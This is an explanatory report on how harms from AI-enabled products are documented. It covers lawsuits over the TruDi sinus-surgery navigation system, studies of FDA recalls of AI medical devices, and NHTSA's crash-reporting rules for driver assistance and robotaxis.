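The software package added in 2021 contains two features, TruSeg and TruPath, according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology*. The package uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

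The system locates the instrument by a different process. According to the FDA's clearance summary for version 3, republished by the software firm Innolitics, a pad generates a magnetic field around the patient's head, which induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument. The system matches an earlier CT or MRI scan to the patient's head, then uses the current to calculate where the tip is and draws it on the scan. Version 2 works the same way.

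If the screen shows the instrument's tip in the wrong place, the most likely causes are therefore the magnetic tracking, the calibration of the instrument or the matching of the scan to the patient. The AI is a more likely cause if the screen shows the tip correctly but mislabels the anatomy or draws a dangerous path. Most of the injury reports allege a wrong instrument location, which suggests that the AI was not the direct cause in those cases. The software update that introduced the AI could still be responsible, because engineers may have changed the tracking code at the same time.

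The system can also show a wrong position without malfunctioning. Its accuracy specification is 2 millimeters RMS (root mean square), a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors, so some readings can be 3 or 4 millimeters off while the system still meets it. In tests for the clearance, version 3 had an error of 0.55 millimeters on the bench and 1.2 millimeters in simulated use. The company submitted no patient data, and according to the summary, none were needed.

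### The two lawsuits

Erin Ralph had sinus surgery in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, who injured a carotid artery, and that a blood clot then caused a stroke. Surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

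Donna Fernihough had a similar operation in May 2023 and alleges that her carotid artery "blew", causing a stroke the same day. She argues that Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, ignored the surgeon's warning about unresolved problems, and set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave that warning. The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Acclarent was measuring. It could refer to how well the software outlines anatomy, which is not directly comparable to a 2-millimeter error in an instrument's position.

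Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the TruDi system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong, and that there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and either the system or its AI. On the three questions, Integra accepts that the device was in use and disputes the rest, while the plaintiffs argue that both the device and its AI contributed.

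According to the suits, the same surgeon performed both operations, so the two strokes are weaker evidence against the device than two strokes under different surgeons would be. He had also been a paid consultant to Acclarent, receiving more than $550,000 through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His attorney said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

Both suits were still under way in February 2026, according to Reuters. In June 2024, the Texas Court of Appeals' *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024) directed the trial court to vacate an order in Ralph's favor, but it did not decide what had caused her stroke. Protective orders keep important evidence in both cases from the public, so even a settlement or verdict might not reveal much about the AI.

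### Why AI makes attribution harder

When software misses a finding, the harm usually looks like the ordinary course of the disease. In an invented example, 40 of every 100 patients with a certain kind of brain bleed are left disabled if a doctor reads the scan promptly, and 50 of every 100 if the reading comes three hours late. If software causes that delay for 100 such patients, 50 will be disabled, 10 of them because of the delay, but no examination can show which 10. For any one of the 50, the chance that the delay was responsible is one in five, well below the "more likely than not" standard that American civil courts generally require. A physician reviewing the cases one at a time could blame the bleed every time, and the 10 injuries caused by the delay would go undetected.

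A clinician also usually stands between the AI's output and the patient. For example, the company's warning in the November 2021 TruDi recall describes harm that could follow if the surgeon fails to detect the error. An investigator then has to decide how much of the harm to attribute to the wrong output and how much to the clinician's reliance on it.

Sometimes the output is correct and the clinician misreads it. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that expresses a patient's risk of diabetes as log odds, which few people can convert to a probability in their heads. Log odds of 0 mean a 50 percent chance, and log odds of 2 mean about 88 percent. A doctor who took 2 for a low score would make a serious mistake even though the algorithm had worked correctly. MAUDE has no field for this kind of interaction between people and AI, and Babic and colleagues found that many reports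 coded as algorithm malfunctions described errors by technicians or analysts.

Software can also change before anyone investigates. The 2023 TruDi recall covered two builds of version 2.3.1, and Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2. After the update, a hospital can no longer reproduce the fault on its own machine, and an investigator who tests the newer version may mistakenly clear the older one.

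Finally, the hospital may not have kept the data. The FDA's clearance summary lists patient data archiving as "Not supported" in version 2 of TruDi and as a new function in version 3. The FDA cleared version 3 in July 2023, after both operations in the lawsuits. Version 2 may still have kept technical logs, and the hospital may have recorded video of the surgery. But if nobody saved what was on the screen, the main evidence is the surgeon's memory.

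### Evidence that would settle a case

To find out whether the AI contributed to the harm, an investigator would need the device's input data, the output the clinician saw, the exact software version and settings, and a timed record of what the clinician did next. The investigator would also need independent evidence of the right answer, such as a later scan or a second expert's reading.

With these, the investigator can rerun the case. The first run should use the same version and data, to check that it reproduces the original output. The second should turn off only the AI. For TruDi, that would mean replaying the sensor readings without the machine learning features. If the instrument's tip still appeared in the wrong place, the AI would not be needed to explain the error, and the investigator could go on to test the instrument's calibration. If the tip moved to the right place, the AI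 or its connection to the tracking software would probably be the cause. If the original display had shown the tip in the right place, the investigator would instead check the anatomical labels and the suggested path.

Other products need different tests. Medtronic could run the stored heart signals from the 16 reports with and without its AI, and let outside cardiologists judge which rhythms were abnormal. HeartFlow could give the same scan to a second analyst. For Sonio Detect, specialists could label the original images without seeing the program's answers. If a program consists entirely of AI, testing it with the AI turned off isn't useful, so the investigator would compare its output with the correct one. However good the data are, the investigator would then have to judge what the clinician would have done differently with the correct output.

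In the HeartFlow and Medtronic cases, the manufacturer ran the investigation and had an interest in the result. Babic and colleagues recommend an independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before companies file their reports. Waiting for the findings could make companies miss the 30-day deadline, so it may be better to file first and investigate afterwards. The number of cases should be manageable. The injury and death reports they counted average about six a year, although the number is probably higher now that far more AI devices are on the market.

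## Recall records of AI-enabled medical devices

A recall is better evidence of a fault than an adverse event report, because the manufacturer has normally accepted that something is wrong with its product and started to correct it. Recall records do not show whether the fault injured anyone. Researchers have used them to study whether AI devices fail more often than other devices, but their findings seem to contradict each other.

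### How a recall comes about

Manufacturers start almost all recalls themselves. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a correction or removal counts as a recall only if the FDA considers the product to be in violation of the law and would otherwise take legal action. The company has to give its reasons and investigate the cause, and the FDA checks its reasoning. If a company fails to act on a dangerous device, the FDA can order a recall, but it rarely does.

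A recall can be anything from a quick software update to complete removal from the market, so recalled products often stay in use, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). Even when a product is only corrected, the reported harm can be serious. In October 2026, the FDA issued an early alert about the app for Philips's Lumify portable ultrasound, which could fail to recognize a probe that the user had already registered. The app would not scan until the user registered the probe again, which requires a Wi-Fi or phone signal that ambulance crews may not have. Philips recommended updating the instructions for use. It had reported eight serious injuries and four deaths by late September, according to Newsroom America's *FDA Early Alert* (2026). Those reports do not establish that the delays in scanning caused the deaths, and the fault was in registering the probe, not in analyzing images.

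The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by the harm that the fault could do. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)*, summarize them as follows:

- Class I: a reasonable probability of serious harm or death
- Class II: temporary or reversible harm
- Class III: harm is unlikely

A recall's class is a poor guide to the harm patients suffered. All five TruDi recalls were Class II, although Acclarent warned in one that the fault could lead to carotid artery damage. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compares a metal-on-metal hip implant with a surgical stapler that the FDA cleared in the same year. The implant did far more damage to public health, but its recall was only Class II, while the stapler's was Class I. Some harmful products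 are never recalled. Bayer, for example, took its Essure sterilization device off the market without a recall.

### Early recalls and missing clinical tests

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices in November 2024 and reported the results in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 percent), in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events and the loss or delay of a function for 44. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards. Companies started 79 of the recalls (43 percent) within a year of the device's authorization. At the time of the search, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

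The recalls covered about 1.8 million units, meaning copies of the products in circulation rather than injured patients. The US health department told Healthcare Brew that it could not confirm the letter's numbers.

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Recalled devices without reported validation averaged 3.4 recall events each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on stored data and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of recall (2.4 to 14.6). Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the letter, suggested to Healthcare Brew that pressure from investors to launch quickly might contribute to this. Dai also told MedTech Dive that the FDA could revoke a device's clearance after five years if the company had published no clinical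 data or other proof that the device works.

The analysis adjusted for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware. This could matter a great deal because a company may get a new CT or MRI scanner cleared on bench tests, with AI as one component among many, and then recall it for a faulty lock or a software bug that no clinical study of the AI would have found. Large public companies make many of these machines. The link between missing validation and recalls could therefore partly reflect the kind of product.

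*PROACTIVE-AI* describes a program that predicts recalls, in which the number of patients in clinical trials was the most influential factor. This result adds little new evidence because the program's developers used the dataset that Lee and colleagues had compiled, though they present the result as agreement between two independent methods.

Clinical trials also do not guarantee that a device will avoid a recall. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls of high-risk medical* (Craven, 2026) describes a study of 193 high-risk treatment devices that the FDA had approved through its strictest route, which usually requires a clinical study. Companies had issued serious recalls for 35 percent of them, at a median of 2.6 years after approval. Most features of the devices and their trials had no significant association with serious recalls. This suggests that even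 if AI devices went through trials, companies would still find many faults only after patients had started using them. The result does not show that trials are useless for AI, because the devices in the study are more dangerous to begin with.

### Did reports give any warning?

Companies had recalled 43 (4.8 percent) of the 903 AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied. The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days, and half of the recalls came between 263 and 1,092 days. The recall data came from an earlier study by Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, so the 4.8 percent in both papers comes from a single count.

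The study was new in searching both MAUDE and European field safety notices. The team found 909 notices from the 18 countries that matched the AI devices. It dropped those that concerned only accessories or other matters and removed duplicates, since a company often sends the same notice in several countries, which left 179. Two researchers independently coded the problem in each notice and largely agreed.

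A field safety notice is more like a recall than an adverse event report, because the manufacturer issues it after deciding to act. Notices can concern anything from a labeling error to a malfunctioning algorithm. The paper's table lists 41 devices with at least one notice (the text gives 39), but companies had recalled only 15 of them in the United States. The other 26 may include devices that differ between the two markets, devices wrongly matched by name, and devices whose faults companies corrected in the United States without a formal recall. American recall records may therefore miss some faults that manufacturers have acknowledged elsewhere.

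| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled in the US |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Devices with a documented problem were much more likely to have been recalled, but 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither database. Someone watching both databases would have had no warning for about half of the recalled devices. The share without warning could be higher, because Ren and colleagues did not check whether the reports and notices for the other 21 devices came before or after the recall. A recall can itself lead to a European notice or prompt users to report problems.

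American reports alone would have given even less warning, since 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no report in MAUDE. Lin and colleagues found a similar share, with no report for 26 of their 40 recalled devices. Some of these devices may have had no report because the company found the fault in its own tests and corrected it before anyone was hurt, but the records do not show how often that happened.

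### The survival model

To estimate which characteristics go with recalls, Ren and colleagues used a survival model, in which "survival" means staying on the market without a recall. The hazard is the chance that a company recalls a device in the next short period, given that it has not done so already. The model starts from a baseline hazard, which can rise or fall as the device gets older, and multiplies it by a hazard ratio for each characteristic the device has. A ratio of 2 doubles the hazard and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. In simplified form:

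chance of recall by time t = 1 − exp[−(t/λ)^α × HR₁ × HR₂ × …]

Here λ and α describe the baseline, and each HR is a hazard ratio. A device with no recall by August 2024 counts as recall-free only up to that date, so a new device does not look safe merely because it is new.

With only 43 recalls and more than 30 candidate factors, an ordinary model would find many chance patterns. Ren and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian version, which assumes beforehand that only about five factors matter and pulls weak effects toward a ratio of 1. Given the model and the data, the true ratio has a 95 percent probability of being in the credible interval.

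| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| In European notices only | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
| In both databases | 2.77 | 0.87 to 14.28 |
| Problem with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Report with too little information | 3.09 | 0.90 to 12.87 |
| Not eligible for outside review in place of FDA review | 1.67 | 0.86 to 5.05 |
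| Radiology device | 1.52 | 0.84 to 5.20 |
| Information on clinical study missing | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |
| Not eligible for summary reporting | 0.48 | 0.13 to 1.09 |

These intervals are very wide. Only the first two exclude 1, and the second barely does. Combining software with hardware might multiply the hazard by slightly less than two or by more than ten. Ren and colleagues accepted a factor as raising or lowering risk if the model gave at least an 80 percent probability that it did, which leaves up to a one in five chance that it has the opposite effect.

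Their main conclusion, that devices with missing information on clinical studies are recalled more often, looks much stronger in the raw figures than in their model. Companies had recalled 7.2 percent of devices for which this information was missing, 7.8 percent of those without a clinical study, and 2.6 percent of those with one. After the model adjusted for the other characteristics, the roughly threefold difference for missing information shrank to a ratio of 1.39. Some of that reduction occurs because the model is built to pull ratios toward 1. Hardware probably explains some of it too, because companies had recalled 12.1 percent of the devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1 percent of the stand-alone software.

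The uncertainty grows when several factors are combined. For a typical radiology device with hardware, a clinical study and no documented problems, the model estimates a 3.7 percent chance of recall within a year. If the same device instead has a use problem that appears only in European notices, the hazard of recall is about fourteen times as high (3.33 × 4.28). The estimated chance of recall rises to 39 percent, but the interval runs from 7 to 95 percent, which is too wide for a hospital to base a purchasing decision on.

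The model also treats each report or notice as a fixed trait of the device, as if it had existed since the device went on the market. It can therefore show that documented problems and recalls tend to affect the same products, but not that monitoring those problems would have predicted the recalls.

### The causes that companies give

Chen and colleagues compared the recorded causes of recalls among 878 AI devices, devices with software-related recalls, and 510(k) devices without AI. Manufacturers mostly determine the cause themselves.

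| Recorded cause | AI devices (162 recalls) | Software-related (9,639 recalls) | 510(k) devices in general (43,100 recalls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 32% | 7% |
| All software causes, including design | 46% | 39% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 15% | 14% |
| Process control | 7% | 5% | 11% |
| Faulty material or component | 1% | 8% | 11% |
| Still under investigation by the company | 23% | 6% | 9% |

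Software causes nearly half of AI device recalls and less than a tenth of recalls in general. Excluding recalls still under investigation raises its share for AI devices to 60 percent. A high share is unsurprising for products that consist largely of software. The comparison with other software-related devices is harder to interpret, because the team built that group partly by searching recall records, including the field for the cause, for the word "software". The share of software causes in that group therefore depends on how the team searched as well as on how the devices failed.

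Like the problem codes in MAUDE, these categories do not separate AI from conventional software, but Lin and colleagues' examples suggest that ordinary faults are common. They attribute 85 of 113 recalls to software, including programs that flipped images, lost scans or brought up another patient's images for comparison. Other recalls involved grease that caused artifacts in head scans and a scanner loud enough to threaten patients' hearing. One of the few examples that could plainly describe an AI producing wrong results is a program recalled for low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis and treatment. One device accounted for 27 of the recalls.

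Chen and colleagues found "use error" recorded as the cause of only 2 of the 162 AI recalls, which conflicts with Ren and colleagues' finding that problems of use most often triggered recalls. But Ren and colleagues recorded whether a device that had a recall also had a use problem in MAUDE or the European notices. Of the 43 such devices, 12 did, but their recalls may have concerned something else. Companies may also record a confusing screen as a design fault even when the reports describe users' mistakes. Either way, the evidence that misuse triggers recalls is weak.

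### Do companies recall AI devices more often than others?

Lee and colleagues report that 43 percent of recalls came in the first year, which they describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The Reuters investigation in Tuoi Tre News restated this comparison as AI devices having about twice the recall rate of similar products. Lin and colleagues found that companies had recalled 40 of 691 AI devices (5.8 percent) and concluded that this rate is lower than for devices without AI.

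The 43 percent figure is a share of recalls, not of devices, so it does not support that restatement. According to the letter, an estimated 96.6 percent of AI devices go a year without a recall, so companies recall about 3.4 percent in the first year.

The share of recalls that happen early also depends on how long researchers follow the devices. Suppose two groups of devices are equally reliable, and companies recall 1 percent of each group every year. About a tenth of the recalls will fall in the first year if researchers follow a group for ten years, and about half will if they follow it for two. Many AI devices were new when Lee and colleagues searched. For comparison, they cite a study by Dubin and colleagues in which every device had been on the market for at least two years, and some for twelve.

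The two teams also counted recalls differently. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so one fault could produce several events. Dubin and colleagues counted all recalls of a device on the same date as one. This difference may help explain why recalled AI devices averaged 3.0 recalls each and recalled 510(k) devices only 1.7. A few early faults with many recall numbers could also substantially raise the first-year share. Dubin and colleagues do not state a first-year share in their text, so the claim of "double" is hard to check.

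Counting each device once avoids this problem, and AI devices then have fewer recalls.

| Source | Devices | Recalled at least once | Time on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 with AI | 6.3% | From a few months |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 with AI | 5.8% | At least 15 months |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 with AI | 4.8% | From zero |
| Dubin and colleagues | 28,246 cleared by 510(k) | 10.7% | 2 to 12 years |
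| Dhawan and colleagues | 48,376 cleared by 510(k) | 11.1% | Median 9.6 years |

Follow-up time also explains part of this gap. On Lee and colleagues' curve, about 9 percent of AI devices had been recalled nine years after authorization, compared with 12.6 percent of 510(k) devices in the study by Dubin and colleagues. AI devices still have a lower recall rate, but the gap is narrower, and few of them have been on sale for nine years.

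The choice of comparison group matters at least as much. Lin and colleagues relied on published studies of other devices, including surgical and implanted ones, rather than matching AI devices with similar products. About three-quarters of AI devices are in radiology, where Dubin and colleagues found an unusually high recall rate of 16.1 percent. AI devices look even better against that group, but radiology includes many large machines, while most AI devices are stand-alone software. The AI devices that include hardware have a recall rate of 12.1 percent, close to the average for all 510(k) devices even though many have been on sale for less time.

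Most of the apparent advantage of AI devices therefore comes from stand-alone software, which has a rate of 2.1 percent. These programs may have fewer faults, or companies may correct the faults without calling it a recall. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies had not labeled as recalls, and such updates could be common. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which nearly half of radiology AI devices had received new software versions.

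The two claims can also both be true if AI devices have fewer recalls overall but a larger share of them come early. The letter implies that about 22 percent of 510(k) recalls fall in the first year, half the share for AI devices. Applying that figure to the 10.7 percent of devices with a recall gives roughly 2.3 percent of 510(k) devices recalled in their first year, compared with 3.4 percent of AI devices. This estimate is rough because it applies a share of recalls to a count of devices, but it suggests that AI devices have at most a modest excess of early recalls. To measure the difference properly, researchers would have to pair each AI device with a similar non-AI device that the FDA cleared in the same year and compare the time to first recall.

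## Mandatory crash reports for driver assistance and robotaxis

Reports about medical devices often leave it unclear whether AI played any part in an event. Crash reports are clearer on this point, because companies have to report a crash to NHTSA only if the driving system was on or had been on moments earlier. They must report the more serious crashes within five days. But NHTSA has changed the rules since 2021, so counts from different years do not cover the same kinds of crashes. It also does not collect the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

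### Which crashes companies have to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules, which took effect on June 16, 2025. The companies named in the order include carmakers, robotaxi and truck developers, and suppliers of parts and software. The order covered 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing it. A new company does not have to report until NHTSA adds it to the list. If two listed companies share responsibility for a vehicle, one report is enough unless they have different information.

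A crash is any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. The vehicle doesn't have to touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes hard and two cars behind it collide, the crash counts for the robotaxi's operator if someone alleges that the braking contributed.

A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. At 65 miles an hour a car covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so the driver may have been steering by hand for some time before the impact. NHTSA keeps the window this long to allow for handovers between car and driver, and for drivers who are mistaken about which is in control. A report is therefore not proof that the system was driving at the moment of impact, or that it caused the crash.

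If these conditions are met, the deadline depends on the outcome. A company has five calendar days to report a crash in which:

- someone died
- someone went to a hospital for treatment
- an air bag deployed
- a vehicle hit a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist
- a tow truck removed a vehicle, but only if the crash involved an automated driving system

The injured person can be anyone, and the air bag or the tow can involve any vehicle in the crash.

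Automated driving systems also have a monthly category for lesser crashes, which companies must report by the 15th of the following month. It covers crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, and crashes with less damage if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. Level 2 systems have no monthly category, so companies do not have to report a Level 2 crash that meets none of the five-day criteria.

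A company's reporting deadline runs from when it receives "notice" of a crash, which can be information from any source in any form, including data sent by the car, a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it. If the company later learns something new about certain points, such as how badly someone was hurt, it must file an update by the 15th of the next month, but it does not have to look for new information. Failing to report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

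### What changed between 2021 and 2025

NHTSA served the first version of its order on 108 companies in June 2021 and gave them 24 hours to report, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The first amendment, that August, changed only the form and website for filing. The April 2023 version gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and five days to report those with only a tow-away or an air bag deployment, according to the law firm Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. Companies had to report all other crashes involving an automated driving system monthly.

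The table compares the 2023 rules with the current ones. Each row describes the most serious outcome of a crash that meets the 30-second test.

| Most serious outcome | Level 2, 2023 rules | Level 2, now | Automated system, 2023 rules | Automated system, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or vulnerable road user struck | 1 day | 5 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| Air bag deployment | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
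| Tow-away | 5 days | No report | 5 days | 5 days |
| Damage over $1,000 | No report | No report | Monthly | Monthly |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, automated vehicle alone or striking something | No report | No report | Monthly | Monthly |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, automated vehicle struck by another | No report | No report | Monthly | No report |

Two groups of crashes no longer have to be reported. The first is Level 2 crashes in which a car had to be towed but no air bag deployed, nobody went to a hospital, and no pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist was hit. The second is minor collisions in which another vehicle ran into an automated one.

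### How a new threshold breaks a trend

Suppose a carmaker reported 100 Level 2 crashes in the year before the change, and 30 of them involved nothing worse than a tow-away. The next year, its cars have 20 percent more crashes of every kind. It would have filed 120 reports under the old rules, but 36 of those crashes no longer qualify, so it files 84, which is 16 percent fewer than the year before even though its cars had more crashes.

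These numbers are invented, but an analyst could correct a real series the same way. Removing the 30 tow-aways from the first year leaves 70 reports, and the rise from 70 to 84 is again 20 percent. This works only if the older reports reliably record air bags and injuries. The correction is harder for automated driving systems because the new threshold depends on the likely cost of repairs, which companies had less reason to estimate before.

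Other changes affect the count. Before June 2025, several companies might each have had to report the same crash, but now one report is usually enough, so the number of reports can fall even if the number of crashes stays the same. NHTSA's charts also used to list a crash under automated driving if the vehicle was equipped with such a system, but they now sort crashes by the type of system engaged. Some companies had confused driver assistance with automated driving in earlier reports, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct the records.

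NHTSA declined to shorten the 30-second window, arguing that a significant change could make it difficult to compare reporting trends with those under earlier versions. The same objection applies to the thresholds it did change.

### The arguments over the narrower rules

NHTSA justifies the 2025 changes partly by their lower reporting costs. It estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319 under the earlier approval. At NHTSA's estimate of labor costs, the 19,208 hours will cost about $2.4 million, or roughly $22,000 per company. Some of the saving comes from dropping rules that produced little information, such as a requirement to file every month even without a crash.

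After reading thousands of reports, NHTSA also concluded that "fender benders" with minor damage were less likely to help its investigators. It designed the new limits to filter out many of the cases in which someone else hit a stationary automated vehicle.

Independent evidence supports the view that many of the older reports were trivial. In a comment to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) described trying to compare Level 4 vehicles with human drivers. It excluded 25 percent of the unique records it examined because the incident was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there had been no crash. It then excluded 78 percent of the remaining crashes because they were less severe than those people typically report to the police. This left about 17 of every 100 records for the comparison.

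NHTSA has continued to open investigations despite the narrower reports. Inside Global Tech (2026) calls the changes modest and notes that NHTSA opened an investigation of the self-driving company Avride in May 2026 after reviewing video and reports filed under the order.

The argument against the changes is that even a minor crash can reveal a fault. Several commenters asked NHTSA to collect reports of more kinds of incident, including near misses. NHTSA declined because of the extra burden, but it accepted that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary. For example, a robotaxi that stops in moving traffic for no good reason may be hit from behind. NHTSA responds that companies must still report the more severe of these crashes, and that it can also learn of problems from consumer complaints and the news.

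That answer is fairly convincing for automated driving systems, since the threshold excludes only crashes with damage of $1,000 or less. It may exclude fewer crashes than it seems to, because vehicles with many sensors are expensive to repair. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group, says that a small fender bender could easily exceed the limit.

The argument is less convincing for Level 2. A crash that leaves a car needing a tow may be serious even if no one is hurt. If a fault in a Level 2 system caused ten such crashes before one that put someone in the hospital, NHTSA would have received ten reports before the injury under the old rules, but none under the new ones. How often this happens depends on how many of the old reports involved only a tow-away, which NHTSA does not say in its renewal notice.

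### What the filings contain

NHTSA's renewal notice includes estimates of how many reports it will receive in an average year.

| Expected each year | Level 2 | Automated driving systems |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting | 43 | 67 |
| Five-day reports | 3,704 | 2,810 |
| Monthly reports | None | 2,615 |
| Total, before updates | 3,704 | 5,425 |
| Updates to five-day reports | 333 | 112 |

NHTSA first described the Level 2 figure as a high-end estimate, but in May 2026 it said the figure was consistent with the reports it received under the new rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation expects a higher number because carmakers are installing the technology in a growing share of new vehicles.

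Automated driving systems account for more of the expected reports than Level 2 systems, even though Level 2 is in millions of vehicles. This doesn't mean that robotaxis are more dangerous. Almost half of the robotaxi reports are in the monthly category, which Level 2 does not have, and the five-day robotaxi reports include tow-aways. Robotaxi operators also learn of crashes more reliably than Level 2 manufacturers do.

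Deaths and injuries are harder to count than reports. One field on the form records the highest severity alleged, so a crash that killed three people can have the same code as a crash that killed one. That field can therefore be used to count fatal crashes but not deaths. Early reports may also be incomplete, because a manufacturer might learn from the car's data that an air bag deployed without knowing whether anyone was hurt, and the order does not require it to find out.

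One crash can also have several reports, because companies file updates and two companies may have different information. NHTSA assigns an identifier to link them, but the link can fail if a field such as the vehicle identification number is missing or wrong. NHTSA's charts leave out reports in which the type of system is unknown, and some chart totals exceed the number of crashes because one crash can fall into several categories.

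Most Level 2 reports come from Tesla, which makes the Level 2 systems Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving" (FSD). Tesla has filed roughly 85 percent of them, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), an analysis of NHTSA's data for the news site Electrek. NHTSA's average of 86 reports per Level 2 company is therefore misleading. If Tesla files 85 percent of the expected 3,704 reports, the other 42 companies will average about 13 each.

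Lambert's figures are hard to reconcile with NHTSA's. If 4,000 crashes are 85 percent of the total, the whole industry has reported about 4,700 Level 2 crashes since 2021, not many more than NHTSA expects in a single year. Rapid growth could explain part of the gap, since Lambert finds that Tesla's monthly count keeps reaching new highs. NHTSA may also be counting reports, while Lambert counts crashes. Either way, the 85 percent share is better treated as approximate.

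### Why Tesla's share is not a measure of danger

Tesla's share of reports would measure danger only if exposure and the reporting fraction were the same for every carmaker.

Suppose two carmakers have equally safe systems, each with one reportable crash per million miles driven with the system on. In a year, the first carmaker's customers drive 2 billion such miles and the second's drive 1 billion, so the first has 2,000 crashes and the second has 1,000. The first carmaker's cars transmit crash data automatically, and it learns of 85 percent of its crashes. The second relies mostly on customers and lawyers, and learns of 30 percent. The first files 1,700 reports and the second files 300, so the first accounts for 85 percent of all reports even though its system is no more dangerous.

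A much worse system could also produce the same share. If both makes covered the same distance and both companies learned of the same fraction of crashes, an 85 percent share would mean that the first make crashed between five and six times as often as the second. We can't tell from the reports alone which of these cases is true.

Both harmless explanations probably apply to Tesla to some degree. Lambert, who is critical of the company, believes that its drivers cover more miles with driver assistance than those of any other carmaker. Tesla may also learn of more of its crashes than its rivals do. The most common trigger under the new rules is an air bag deployment, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. A connected car can report a deployment without anyone in it making a call.

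Ford's experience shows how much a less connected carmaker can miss. Consumer Reports (2026) cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of the first crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the second when the investigators contacted it after a month. Both crashes attracted attention, and a carmaker in that position is much less likely to hear of one that only deploys an air bag and bruises the driver.

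Where people drive also affects how many crashes are reported. A system that drivers use on city streets will encounter more pedestrians and cyclists than one they use only on highways, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist always requires a report. Researchers might account for some of these differences by reading the written accounts of crashes, but Tesla withholds almost all of its own as confidential.

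None of this means that Tesla's driver assistance is safe. NHTSA can reasonably look first at the company with most of the reported crashes, because a common fault will show up there soonest. But a car buyer can't use Tesla's 85 percent share to judge whether a Tesla is safer than a Ford.

### The dispute over mileage

In March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the order for three years. It received fourteen, four of them from one person. Most supported the renewal but asked for changes. NHTSA replied in May and left the order unchanged.

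IIHS wanted companies to report each month how many miles their vehicles drove in each location. It also asked NHTSA to keep one up-to-date record per crash, including the level of automation in use immediately before impact. NHTSA refused to collect mileage. It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding safety defects, and not currently a program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It argued that adding mileage would change the order's focus and increase the burden. NHTSA can ask a company for mileage when it follows up on a crash.

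This position is reasonable for one kind of warning, because investigators can notice that several vehicles have made the same mistake without knowing their mileage. In the Avride case, a handful of crashes was enough to justify a closer look because NHTSA saw similarities in how the vehicles changed lanes and how they responded to other vehicles and to objects partly blocking the lane.

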